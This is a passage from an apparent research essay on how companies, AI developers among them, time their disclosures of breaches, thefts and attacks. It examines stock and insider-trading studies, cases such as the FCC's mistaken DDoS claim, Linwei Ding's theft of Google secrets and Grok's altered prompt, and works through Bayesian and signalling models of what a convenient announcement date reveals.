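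*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) provides some contrary evidence. It looked at 698 breaches at US businesses in 2011 and 2012 and found no relationship between the number of stolen records and the delay before a breach reached a public database. However, the number of records is a crude measure of harm, and the delay included time before the company knew of the breach.

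Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, asked whether companies choose busy news days to announce data breaches. They measured how busy a day was by counting unrelated items in a front-page business column of the Wall Street Journal. Because a breach announcement could fall on a busy day by chance, they focused on days that companies could have predicted would be busy, using the dates when many firms publish quarterly results. Their data covered 2008 to 2018, but accounts from two universities differ on the sample size. Technical University of Munich's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022) gives more than 8,000 leaks, while FIU Business' *When A Busy News Day May Benefit A Business* gives more than 2,700.

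Companies announced 4.44 per cent more breaches when predictable news was one standard deviation heavier. The effect was stronger for severe breaches and for those with internal causes. The timing seems to have reduced losses, since the median fall in market value was $347 million on a day of average busyness and $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier. These sums are substantial, but the shift in timing is small. If companies made 100 announcements on ordinary days, they would make about 104 on an equal number of busy ones, and nearly all of those would have come out then regardless of other news.

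Schuetz gave the example of Facebook, which disclosed a hack affecting 50 million users during Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings. Facebook may have had little choice of day, though, because it has European users and European privacy law allows 72 hours to notify the regulator, as *Crisis Communication in the Face of Data Breaches* (2024) explains. Schuetz planned to revisit the research after five years to see whether CIRCIA had changed companies' behaviour, but the law can't do that until its detailed rule is final.

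A delay also gives people who know about a breach time to trade on it. Mitts and Talley (2019), in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, studied put options, which give the holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price and so gain value when the share falls. They found 145 breaches at listed companies between 2010 and 2015 and kept about fifty for which they could find comparable firms with enough options trading. In the two months before disclosure, the breached firms had about 43% to 112% more outstanding put contracts than the matched firms (0.36 to 0.75 log points). When the study also compared each firm with its own earlier trading, the difference fell to about 30% to 38% (0.26 to 0.32 log points).

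Some traders apparently knew the news in advance. They could have been hackers, people the hackers had tipped off, or the company's own staff, and their trades don't show why the company waited. Outsiders can also choose when to disclose. In 2016 the investment fund Muddy Waters bet against the pacemaker maker St. Jude Medical before revealing a security flaw in its devices, and the shares fell about 8 per cent.

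Later studies looked more closely at trading by insiders. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, Lin, Sapp and colleagues found unusual insider sales before 258 breach announcements between 2011 and 2016. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on an undisclosed attack where state law clearly required the company to report it.

Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, examined 250 incidents from 2010 to 2021 and found that insider sales rose sharply in the ten days before a company's stated discovery date. Extra sales occurred in 24 per cent of cases. Lin and She infer that some companies give a false discovery date to gain time. They had no company logs to confirm this, and some of the sales may have had other causes. If they are right, measuring a disclosure lag from the stated discovery date can understate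 it.

### What an AI developer might want

AI developers have further reasons to care about the date.

A company can gain **influence on export controls** by choosing when to disclose. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a developer that supports the restrictions benefits if evidence of Chinese copying appears while officials are considering them. In its February 2026 post on distillation, Anthropic argued that copying on the scale it described requires advanced chips, so the copying campaigns strengthened the case for controls. A company with this motive has a reason to publish close to the date of a decision, which could mean rushing out an unfinished report or holding back a finished one.

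The post could also discredit three rivals, since it attributed much of their progress to American models. Such an accusation helps the accuser most while people are admiring the rival's latest product. The accuser therefore has a reason to publish early, when it has had the least time to investigate.

A theft or misuse report can **advertise what a model can do**, because people rarely bother to steal or hack with weak models. Arthur Mensch promoted Mistral's next model while confirming that an old one had leaked. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that its own models had broken into Hugging Face was embarrassing, but it also advertised their hacking ability. This gives companies another reason to publish early or close to a product launch.

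A company's **reputation for safety** can be a reason to disclose a breach or to keep quiet about it. *Crisis Communication in the Face of Data Breaches* reports that organisations have had more control over press coverage when they disclosed breaches themselves, and that delay has often drawn harsh criticism. The accountancy firm Deloitte, which sells security services, had an obvious reason not to want to admit a breach. But *A framework for effective corporate communication after cyber security incidents* (2020) suggests that its delay may have prompted the whistleblower who went to The Guardian. An AI developer that markets itself as careful has a similar problem. Regular disclosure also has a longer-term drawback, because it makes a later silence harder to explain. Jin and colleagues mention this as a reason firms sometimes withhold even good news.

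Before a **share sale**, a company would normally want to delay bad news and bring forward anything that makes its technology look valuable. The best example is from outside AI. Hackers took data on 57 million people from Uber in October 2016, but the public didn't learn of it until November 2017, when Uber was still privately held and the Japanese investor SoftBank was preparing to buy shares. Mitts and Talley write that the disclosure caused SoftBank to cut its valuation of Uber by nearly a third. Uber had other serious troubles that year, so the breach probably explains only part of the cut.

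The effect of disclosure on a company's share price may depend on the company's size. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 54 filings under the SEC's new rule and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07 per cent between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49 per cent, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43 per cent. Block did not adjust for movements in the wider market, but the difference suggests that disclosure is less likely to hurt the share price of a very large company such as Alphabet than that of a small one. There appears to be no public evidence that an AI developer has changed the timing of an incident announcement to suit a share sale.

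**Legal exposure** is probably the most common reason companies stay silent about attacks, according to Amir and colleagues. Companies usually say that an attack was immaterial, but the researchers think they are probably avoiding the lawsuits that follow disclosure almost automatically. Similarly, OpenAI named its own models as the source of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and California sued it in November. Companies can also be sued for hiding bad news, which gives them a reason to disclose it early. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) concludes from a model of this risk that stricter laws may bring out more information, although they also discourage firms from volunteering good news. In the 2018 study, the companies that disclosed were more often in high-tech industries, where lawsuits are more common.

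### Ordinary reasons to wait

A developer with none of these motives might still take weeks to publish, most often because **its investigation is unfinished**. Jia, Pan and Shan analysed 19,255 US breaches reported between 2005 and 2024 in *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*. They found a median delay of 30 days and a mean of 59, though they counted from the breach in some cases and from its discovery in others. Insider breaches took about 79 days longer to report than others, which fits other research showing that insiders are harder to detect because they already have legitimate access.

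A company that discloses quickly may have to give up some accuracy. Bell (2026) found in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* that after the SEC's rule took effect, companies disclosed incidents much sooner, but their first filings were shorter, less specific and more likely to need a follow-up. Investors still reacted more strongly to these filings than to other breach announcements, so an incomplete early report can be useful. Investigating mass querying is particularly slow if an AI developer must connect thousands of accounts to one employer. The developer could announce the querying first and name the culprit later, but reporters would ask on the first day who did it.

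**An unpatched flaw** is a better reason for delaying disclosure than an unanswered question, because early publication can lead to a second attack. Lin and She describe this risk as a standard objection to short deadlines. After a breach of 77 million PlayStation accounts in 2011, Sony said it had briefly delayed disclosure because it needed to fix its systems. This reason becomes less convincing as the weeks pass, unless the repair depends on other companies or on customers updating their software.

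It can be hard to tell this reason from a selfish one. The companies that Lin and She suspected of giving false discovery dates tended to report close to the legal deadline and to describe their repairs in more detail. They may have used the extra time to protect their customers, to prepare a more reassuring announcement, or both.

**Police may ask a company to wait**, for instance so that an intruder doesn't learn of the investigation and destroy evidence. Listed companies in the United States have a formal route for this, because the attorney general can delay their filings. Amir and colleagues looked for such requests in their 47 withheld cases and found none. The sample is small and police don't always publicise their requests, but the finding is a reason to ask for details when a company offers this explanation. Once the investigation is over, the company can often name the agency and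 the dates, even if it can't discuss the evidence.

Finally, a developer may need **to protect its detection methods**. If it reveals that it caught a group of false accounts by their payment details or the timing of their questions, the operators will change both. Anthropic says the resellers in its case were already disguising their traffic. A developer might reasonably watch such a network for several weeks to find the remaining accounts before closing any of them. Once it closes them, the operators know they have been caught, though not how. Protecting its methods is then still a good reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker reason to withhold the dates or the fact that the campaign took place.

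## Which earlier claims of theft or attack were proved or disproved?

None of these reasons for choosing a date shows whether the incident happened. In the clearest older cases, the deciding evidence came out because an inspector or prosecutor could demand records that the public could not see.

| Claim | Made public | Main alternative explanation | Evidence that mattered most | Wait for that evidence |
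|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US agency: attackers disabled its comment website | May 2017 | Television viewers overloaded it | Inspector's review of logs and internal records; no attack | 15 months |
| US prosecutors: Linwei Ding stole Google's AI secrets | March 2024 | He never meant to use the files | Upload logs and files found by the FBI; conviction for theft | 22 months |
| xAI: OpenAI obtained its secrets through former staff | September 2025 | Any theft was the employees' own doing | None; a judge dismissed the case before trial | Not settled |
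| DeepSeek: attacks forced it to limit registrations | January 2025 | New users overloaded it | Security firms' measurements, which confirm attacks but not their effect | Up to 4 days |
| xAI: an unauthorised change caused its chatbot's political answers | May 2025 | Somebody in charge approved the change | None in public | Not settled |
| Anthropic: human error exposed its source code | March 2026 | An intruder took it | The code was in a public release; the cause rests on Anthropic's word | None for the leak itself |

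### The attack that did not happen

On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver devoted his television programme to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. He told viewers to write in its favour to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications in the United States. The FCC's website for public comments on proposed rules broke down that night. The agency's chief information officer, David Bray, then announced that its analysis had revealed "multiple distributed denial-of-service attacks". In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, somebody directs many machines to send requests to a website until it can no longer answer genuine visitors.

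The obvious alternative was that John Oliver's viewers had overwhelmed the FCC's website with objections to the planned repeal of its net neutrality rules. That would have been more awkward for the agency to admit than an attack. When Senator Ron Wyden asked for details, the agency cited its server logs and, according to Gizmodo Australia, told him that automated programs, apparently running on cloud servers, had sent rapid, resource-heavy requests that blocked everyone else.

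A server log records each request, usually with the time, the sender's address and sometimes the link that led there. A crowd of real visitors and an attack both cause a sudden jump in requests, so the total does little to distinguish them. Real visitors come after something prompts them, often through one particular link, and then behave in slightly different ways. Machines under one person's control are more likely to start together and repeat the same request. But a clever attacker could imitate a crowd or hide behind a real one, so an investigator also has to check whether the suspicious traffic was large enough to cause the failure.

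The FCC's inspector general, its independent internal watchdog, reported in August 2018 that the alleged attack had not happened. The surge began minutes after the programme's segment ended, according to Nextgov's *FCC IG Says the Alleged Net Neutrality DDoS Attack Never Happened* (2018). PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* quotes the finding that viewers had followed links the programme gave them, and that flaws in the system's design had added to the traffic. The inspector general did find some anomalous activity, but it was tiny compared with the viral traffic and showed too little sign of coordination, Federal Times (2018) reported. The FCC may therefore have been right that there were bots, but they did not explain the breakdown.

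Investigators also asked the FCC for the analysis Bray had cited as evidence of an attack, and learned that no such analysis existed. According to a summary of the findings in the Benton Institute's *Report on Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service Attacks*, the FCC's own expert on the comment system had disagreed with Bray, and the agency never reported the supposed attack to the government's computer emergency team, although federal policy required it to. The FBI told investigators that it had no intelligence of a coordinated attack.

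None of this proves that Bray lied. He may have been wrong but very sure of himself. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, blamed him for the false account, but also said Bray had told the chairman's office he was "99.9% confident" that outsiders had deliberately tied up the server. FedScoop's *FCC’s IG, Pai slam ex-CIO Bray for ‘inaccurate information’* reports that the inspector general referred the matter to federal prosecutors in January 2018 and that they declined to bring charges that June. The referral explains some of the fifteen-month wait. During that wait, the FCC gave Congress inaccurate information about the incident and, in December 2017, voted to repeal the rules.

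### A theft proved in court

Linwei Ding's case had the opposite outcome, at least on the main point. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began taking confidential files on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

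Google caught Ding only after he uploaded more files from China in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his earlier network activity and found the original uploads, 587 days after he made the first one. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on days when he was in China.

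Investigators relied on Google's upload logs until January 2024, when the FBI searched Ding's home, obtained a warrant for his accounts and found more than 1,000 of the confidential files. A grand jury indicted him that March on four counts of theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The 2025 indictment expanded the case to seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

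By the end of the trial, the argument was mostly about Ding's intent. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. On 29 January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

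An FBI official said in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". But on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions and kept the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not presented enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

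The dates were part of the problem. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes a hearing at which Chhabria pointed out that Ding had finished the uploads by the spring of 2023, while the evidence that he planned to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. Prosecutors replied that he could have had the plan from the start. They also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own laptop, but the judge said they had not presented that download to the jury as a theft. The ruling means that prosecutors had not proved Ding wanted to help the Chinese state when he committed the theft they charged, though it doesn't establish that he had no such wish.

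To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, a jury has to find that the information was a valuable secret, that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant knowingly took it to benefit someone other than the owner. It doesn't have to find that anyone used the information or that it improved a rival's product. Ding's start-up had circulated a document saying that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, which is good evidence of what he hoped to do, but not evidence that he did it. The secrets concerned chips, networking hardware and data-centre software, not model weights.

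Accounts differ on how much Ding stole. The department's announcement of the verdict mentions more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets, while Courthouse News gives the government's figures as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The larger count probably covers everything Ding uploaded, including confidential files that did not contain a charged secret.

Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. The maximum was ten years for each count.

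The State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network in October, while his appeal was pending, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported China's objections. The government can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so they are not further proof of his links to China.

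### A lawsuit that ended before the evidence

In September 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away employees and encouraging them to bring xAI's secrets, including source code. The companies compete directly, and Musk helped found OpenAI before falling out with it, so both sides' motives were open to suspicion.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and had instead described the conduct of eight people who left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI alleged that two of them had stolen source code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter. But it did not allege that the recruiter had told them to, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade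 secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*.

xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused in March, saying that it should have investigated the facts before it sued, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. xAI filed a new version, and on 15 June she dismissed that one too, this time without permission to amend it. Asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The order ended the case in her court, and only an appeals court could revive it.

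Lin decided that the facts xAI alleged, even if true, would not amount to a violation by OpenAI. At this stage, a US judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and doesn't weigh evidence, so Lin did not decide whether any employee took code. xAI has sued one former engineer separately.

xAI's case differs from Ding's mainly in access to records. Google could trace the files to Ding's personal account, and the FBI could then get a warrant for its contents. xAI could examine its own systems, but any proof that its secrets had reached OpenAI was probably on OpenAI's computers or in OpenAI employees' messages. A plaintiff can normally demand such material only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. This rule protects companies from rivals who sue first and look for evidence later, but a company with a true complaint can lose because the other side holds the proof.

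### DeepSeek's crowded week

On 27 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek limited new registrations "due to large-scale malicious attacks", according to a status notice quoted in The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. DeepSeek's assistant had by then overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's list of free apps, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day, according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that DeepSeek, like the FCC, mistook heavy traffic for malicious activity, since a small company with millions of new visitors might run out of servers even without an attack.

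DeepSeek gave no details and did not answer reporters' questions, but outsiders had traffic measurements within days. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reported that the Chinese security firm NSFOCUS detected waves of DDoS traffic against DeepSeek's address on 25, 26 and 27 January. The third wave began just after 6 p.m. Beijing time, about six hours before DeepSeek's announcement. When DeepSeek moved its service to a different address, the attackers followed, according to NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*.

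Another Chinese firm, XLab, counted the commands attackers sent to botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) says XLab saw at least two botnets join the attack on 30 January, with over a hundred times as many commands as two days earlier. This is better evidence than a traffic graph, because new users can also increase traffic but don't generate botnet commands. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and had an interest in presenting DeepSeek as a victim. Still, the two firms' findings broadly agree, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that attacks took place.

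It is less clear whether the attacks forced DeepSeek to limit registrations. XLab dated the first attacks to 3 or 4 January, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*. That was weeks before the surge of users, which makes it harder to dismiss the attacks as legitimate traffic. But DeepSeek apparently withstood them for about three weeks and limited registrations only when the new users arrived. XLab attributes the delay to the attackers' methods becoming more effective on 27 and 28 January. The attacks and the surge of users probably both contributed. Measuring how much each did would require DeepSeek's server logs and the amount of traffic its systems could handle, roughly what the FCC's inspector general had to establish.

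The measurements are even weaker evidence of who was responsible. The Global Times headline highlighted American IP addresses among the thousands involved, but an address in a botnet usually belongs to the owner of a hijacked computer, who may be in a different country from the attacker and know nothing about the attack.

### Who changed Grok's instructions?

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next evening xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any user's message. Gizmodo noted that xAI did not name the person who made the change.

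The technical part of this is plausible, because a new instruction would explain why Grok suddenly raised one subject in reply to all kinds of questions. A bias learned in training would be unlikely to appear overnight. The claim that the change was unauthorized is much harder to check, because only people at xAI could know whether someone senior had approved it.

xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process, and promised checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The promise implies that at least one employee had been able to do so before. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. Two such incidents in three months could mean that xAI's controls were poor, or that "unauthorized"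 was a convenient description of decisions the company regretted. Public evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

xAI afterwards published Grok's prompts on GitHub. This lets outsiders read the instructions, provided that the published text matches what the chatbot actually receives. It can't tell them who gave the order in May. A dated record of the edit, with the employee's account and any messages about approval, would go much further, and xAI could release one with the name removed.

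Outsiders can check only part of what happened in Anthropic's two leaks in March 2026. The company first left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. Days later it released about 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, its programming tool. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the second leak was a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach". Outsiders could confirm that the code was out because it was in a release that customers could download. This is consistent with a mistake, since an intruder would have had little reason to publish stolen code through the company's own release. But as with Grok, the company is the only source for what its employees did.

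### Why these cases give no rate of false claims

Only the FCC and Ding cases ended with an official finding on the central facts. The FCC's claim was false and the claim against Ding was mostly true, but these two cases don't show how often such claims are false.

Two cases are far too few to estimate how often companies' claims are false, and people don't choose at random which claims to investigate. Suppose companies make 100 claims, of which 10 are false. If outsiders investigate claims that look suspicious, and settle 5 false ones and 5 true ones, half of the settled claims will be false. If false claims are instead harder to expose, and outsiders settle 1 false claim and 30 true ones, the share falls to about 3 per cent. Nobody has a complete list of claims that would show which example is closer to reality. Such a list would also omit incidents that companies keep to themselves, as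 OpenAI did with its 2023 intrusion.

Some claims are also hard to classify as true or false. Prosecutors were right that Ding stole from Google but failed to prove that he did it for China. DeepSeek was under attack but may have overstated what the attacks did. Counting these claims as true would hide the doubtful parts, which readers most need to be careful about, but counting them as false would be worse because the theft and the attacks did happen.

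The FCC is a public agency with an inspector general who could question its staff and read its files, but a private AI company has no equivalent. If such a company wrongly blamed hackers for an outage, and nobody sued or investigated, outsiders could probably never prove the claim false.

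## How much does convenient timing reveal?

Outsiders who can't inspect a company's records often draw conclusions from the date of its announcement. When a developer accuses a foreign rival of copying its model, many people will doubt the accusation if it comes a few days before a vote on chip exports. Whether they should depends on how often a company with a true accusation would publish it in the same week.

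### What a convenient date does to the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Its odds form compares two explanations, A and B:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of A against B before we see the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after we see it. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if A is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if B is right. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it looks.

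A company's claim that its model was stolen or hacked has four possible explanations in this example. The claim may be accurate, and the company either gave no thought to the date or chose it for effect. The company may instead have exaggerated a real incident or made one up. The evidence is the claim's convenient timing, close to an event where it would help the company. All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI companies.

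| Explanation | Chance before seeing the date | Chance of a convenient date | Product | Chance after seeing the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, not timed | 50% | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| Accurate, timed | 25% | 80% | 20% | 39% |
| Exaggerated | 20% | 60% | 12% | 24% |
| Fabricated | 5% | 80% | 4% | 8% |

The products add up to 51 per cent, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. In this example, a company that times its claims still misses a convenient date 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because its lawyers are slow or because it has in mind an audience outsiders don't know about.

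If the claim is accurate, the odds that the company deliberately timed it start at 1 to 2. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, 80 divided by 30 or about 2.7, gives 4 to 3, which raises the probability from about 33 to 57 per cent. The probability that the incident happened at all changes much less, from 95 to 92 per cent, and the probability that the company described it accurately falls from 75 to 69 per cent.

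In this example, a convenient date is mostly evidence about motive. A truthful company can choose when to disclose as easily as a lying one, so the date doesn't help distinguish a true claim timed for convenience from a fabricated one. The odds between those two are 5 to 1 whether or not we consider the date.

Other inputs give different results:

| Invented case | Chance the incident happened, before and after | Chance the claim is accurate, before and after |
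|---|---|---|
| Main example | 95%, 92% | 75%, 69% |
| Crowded calendar | 95%, 94% | 75%, 72% |
| Company with a poor record | 70%, 59% | 50%, 38% |
| Honest companies never choose their dates | 95%, 80% | 75%, 19% |

When the calendar is crowded with events, most dates are close to one, so even a claim that the company didn't deliberately time has a 63 per cent chance of a convenient date. The other chances rise to 90, 80 and 90 per cent. The date is then almost no evidence of whether the company timed its claim.

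For the company with a poor record, the starting chances are 35, 15, 20 and 30 per cent. The likelihood ratio between a fabricated incident and a real one is about 1.6, as in the main example, but the percentages change more because there was more doubt to begin with.

The lesson doesn't hold in the last row, where 75 per cent of claims are accurate, no honest company picks its date, and only 5 per cent of honest claims land on a convenient date by accident. A convenient date is then a reason to doubt that the incident happened, and a stronger reason to doubt the company's description of it. These assumptions might be realistic if a strict law made companies publish within days of discovery, but AI companies face no such law, and many have lawful reasons to pick a date. As long as a quarter of all claims are accurate but deliberately timed, as in the main example, the chance that a claim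 made on a convenient date is fabricated can't rise above about 11 per cent, even if untimed claims never fall on convenient dates.

### How often chance would do the same

The chance that a claim made without regard to timing falls on a convenient date can be estimated. Suppose a year has 12 notable events, such as hearings, launches and funding rounds, and that any date within seven days of one counts as convenient. Each event then covers 15 days, so a random date misses a particular event with probability 350/365, or about 0.96. It misses all twelve with probability (350/365)^12, or about 0.60. A company that picked its date at random would therefore look suspicious about 40 per cent of the time, or about 63 per cent with 24 events. The 30 per cent in the main example corresponds to eight or nine events.

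This calculation assumes that the events fall at random through the year, independently of one another and of the disclosure. Real calendars are less random, because legislatures have recesses and technology companies like to launch products in the same few weeks, so 40 per cent is only a rough guide. If the 12 events were evenly spaced, their windows would not overlap and would cover 180 days, or 49 per cent of the year. If they came in six same-day pairs that fell at random, the figure would drop to about 22 per cent.

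A more serious error is to choose the event after seeing the date. A critic who knows when a post appeared can look for a hearing near that date and, if there was none, for a product launch, a court date, a summit or a rival's new model. The calculation has to include every event the critic would have accepted, not just the one they found. If there were 50 such events in the year, a random date would fall near at least one of them 88 per cent of the time. Critics can make chance matches less likely by being more specific. If they count only the seven days before each of 12 events, a random date will match about 21 per cent of the time.

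The "law of truly large numbers", cited in teaching notes from the CHANCE course on probability, is that with a large enough sample, almost any strange thing is likely to happen. It comes from *Methods for studying coincidences* (Diaconis and Mosteller, 1989). *Coincidences* (Singal, 2004) highlights another of their points, that people remember notable matches and forget ordinary cases. Reporters have little reason to write about the timing of an accusation made in an uneventful week, so examples of suspicious timing gathered from the news will almost all be accusations that coincided with a notable event.

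*Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* argues that coincidences are still useful because they suggest that some unknown cause may be operating. A reporter who notices that a disclosure came two days before a hearing has good reason to ask the company when it finished its investigation, but not yet enough evidence to draw a conclusion.

### Bombshells before a deadline

So far the chance that a liar picks a convenient date has been an assumption. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) derives it from what the liar wants. Its model also suits accusations better than the disclosure models described earlier do, because the audience can't verify the news immediately and learns only gradually whether it is true.

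Gratton and colleagues' main example is a political campaign that has damaging material about an opponent and wants voters to believe it on election day. The campaign knows whether the material is real or fake, meaning whether further checking would tend to confirm or debunk it. The material arrives at a random time, and the campaign can release it then, later or never. An early release leaves more time for somebody to expose a fake, but it also makes the campaign look more confident, so voters initially find the material more credible. The researchers call this a trade-off between credibility and scrutiny.

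They then look for an equilibrium, a state in which the campaign can't do better by changing its timing and voters' beliefs match what campaigns do. If every fake came out on the last day, voters would trust anything released earlier, so a campaign with a fake could gain by releasing it slightly sooner. Voters would learn nothing from the date if fakes came out at the same times as real scandals, and a campaign with a fake would then wait to avoid scrutiny. In the equilibrium the researchers focus on, campaigns release real material as soon as they get it. They release fakes later on average, and never release some of them. Voters' initial belief in a release falls as the election approaches, by just enough to cancel the benefit of facing less scrutiny.

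The simplest version of the model has a formula for that belief. Suppose a fake released ten weeks before the election has a 50 per cent chance of exposure, a fake released on the last day has none, and voters give a last-day release a 40 per cent chance of being real. By the formula, voters initially give the early release a 67 per cent chance of being real. If it is fake, half the time it is exposed and belief drops to zero, and half the time it survives and belief rises to 80 per cent. The average is 40 per cent, the same as for a last-day release, so a campaign with a fake does equally well with either date. A campaign with real material is certain to reach 80 per cent by releasing it early, so it doesn't wait.

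The evidence that convenient timing points to a false claim is suggestive but thin. Gratton and colleagues studied 15 scandals from the first terms of five US presidents between 1977 and 2008. They dated each scandal by its first mention in the Washington Post and used later coverage and court decisions to classify it as real or fake. Real scandals were scattered across the four years, while most of the fake ones came out in the last quarter before the election. Over the whole term, a difference this large would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time (p = 0.114), which most researchers would not count as significant. The result is much stronger in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003), but it rests on ten scandals. The researchers also classified the scandals themselves, although they report that recoding the one they found hard to classify did not change the overall picture.

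The researchers had more data on companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Their model predicts that a company expecting to disappoint investors will leave less time between announcing the sale and the first day of trading. US companies that later did worse than the market tended to leave shorter gaps. The full pattern the model predicts held when the researchers measured performance after five years (403 companies) but not after three (529 companies). They add that this doesn't show why the gaps were shorter, since weaker companies may have needed the money sooner.

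AI companies differ from these campaigns in ways that mostly weaken the inference from a late date. The biggest difference is in how well the public can check a claim. If the public could never expose a fake, however long it had, the formula would give the same belief for every date, and the timing would reveal nothing. An accusation published the day before a vote is a bad sign only if publishing it two months earlier would have let somebody check it. Claims of mass querying come close to being uncheckable, because the developer holds the logs. A report with indicators of compromise fits the formula much better, because it gives outsiders something to check.

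Export controls also have no equivalent of an election day, because officials revise them repeatedly. A developer that wins one decision with a false claim will want officials to believe its claims again next year. Gratton and colleagues allow for an uncertain deadline, but not for a sender with a reputation to protect afterwards.

The model's truthful sender has no reason to wait, either. A real developer may need to repair a flaw or finish an investigation first, so late but honest reports are more common than the model allows. It may also wait for the week of a vote, when legislators pay most attention. Gratton and colleagues considered a similar motive as a rival explanation for scandals before elections. They argue that if this motive were the main explanation, real and fake scandals would bunch together in the same way, but the scandals they studied did not. Nobody can yet run the same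 comparison on AI companies, because too few of their claims have been clearly shown to be true or false.

A developer's uncertainty about its own claim, for instance about who was behind a set of accounts, matters less. The researchers' results still held when they extended the model to a sender with only a rough idea of whether its material is sound.

*Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) models how the age of evidence affects when a sender discloses it. The facts change over time, and the sender obtains one piece of hard evidence at a random moment. If the evidence has a date that the audience can verify, the sender publishes good news immediately, because waiting can't make it look fresher, and publishes bad news only once it is old enough to do no harm. If the evidence has no verifiable date, a patient sender whom the audience already regards well may hold back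 good news and later present it as fresh.

Proof that a rival is copying its model could be good news for an AI developer in a policy debate, and it is more useful if the copying is still going on. Anthropic's post on distillation gave no start dates, so readers could not tell how old its evidence was. Dates would have let readers rule out that Anthropic had held anything back, though their absence is no sign that it did.

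### Do people believe a company that confesses first?

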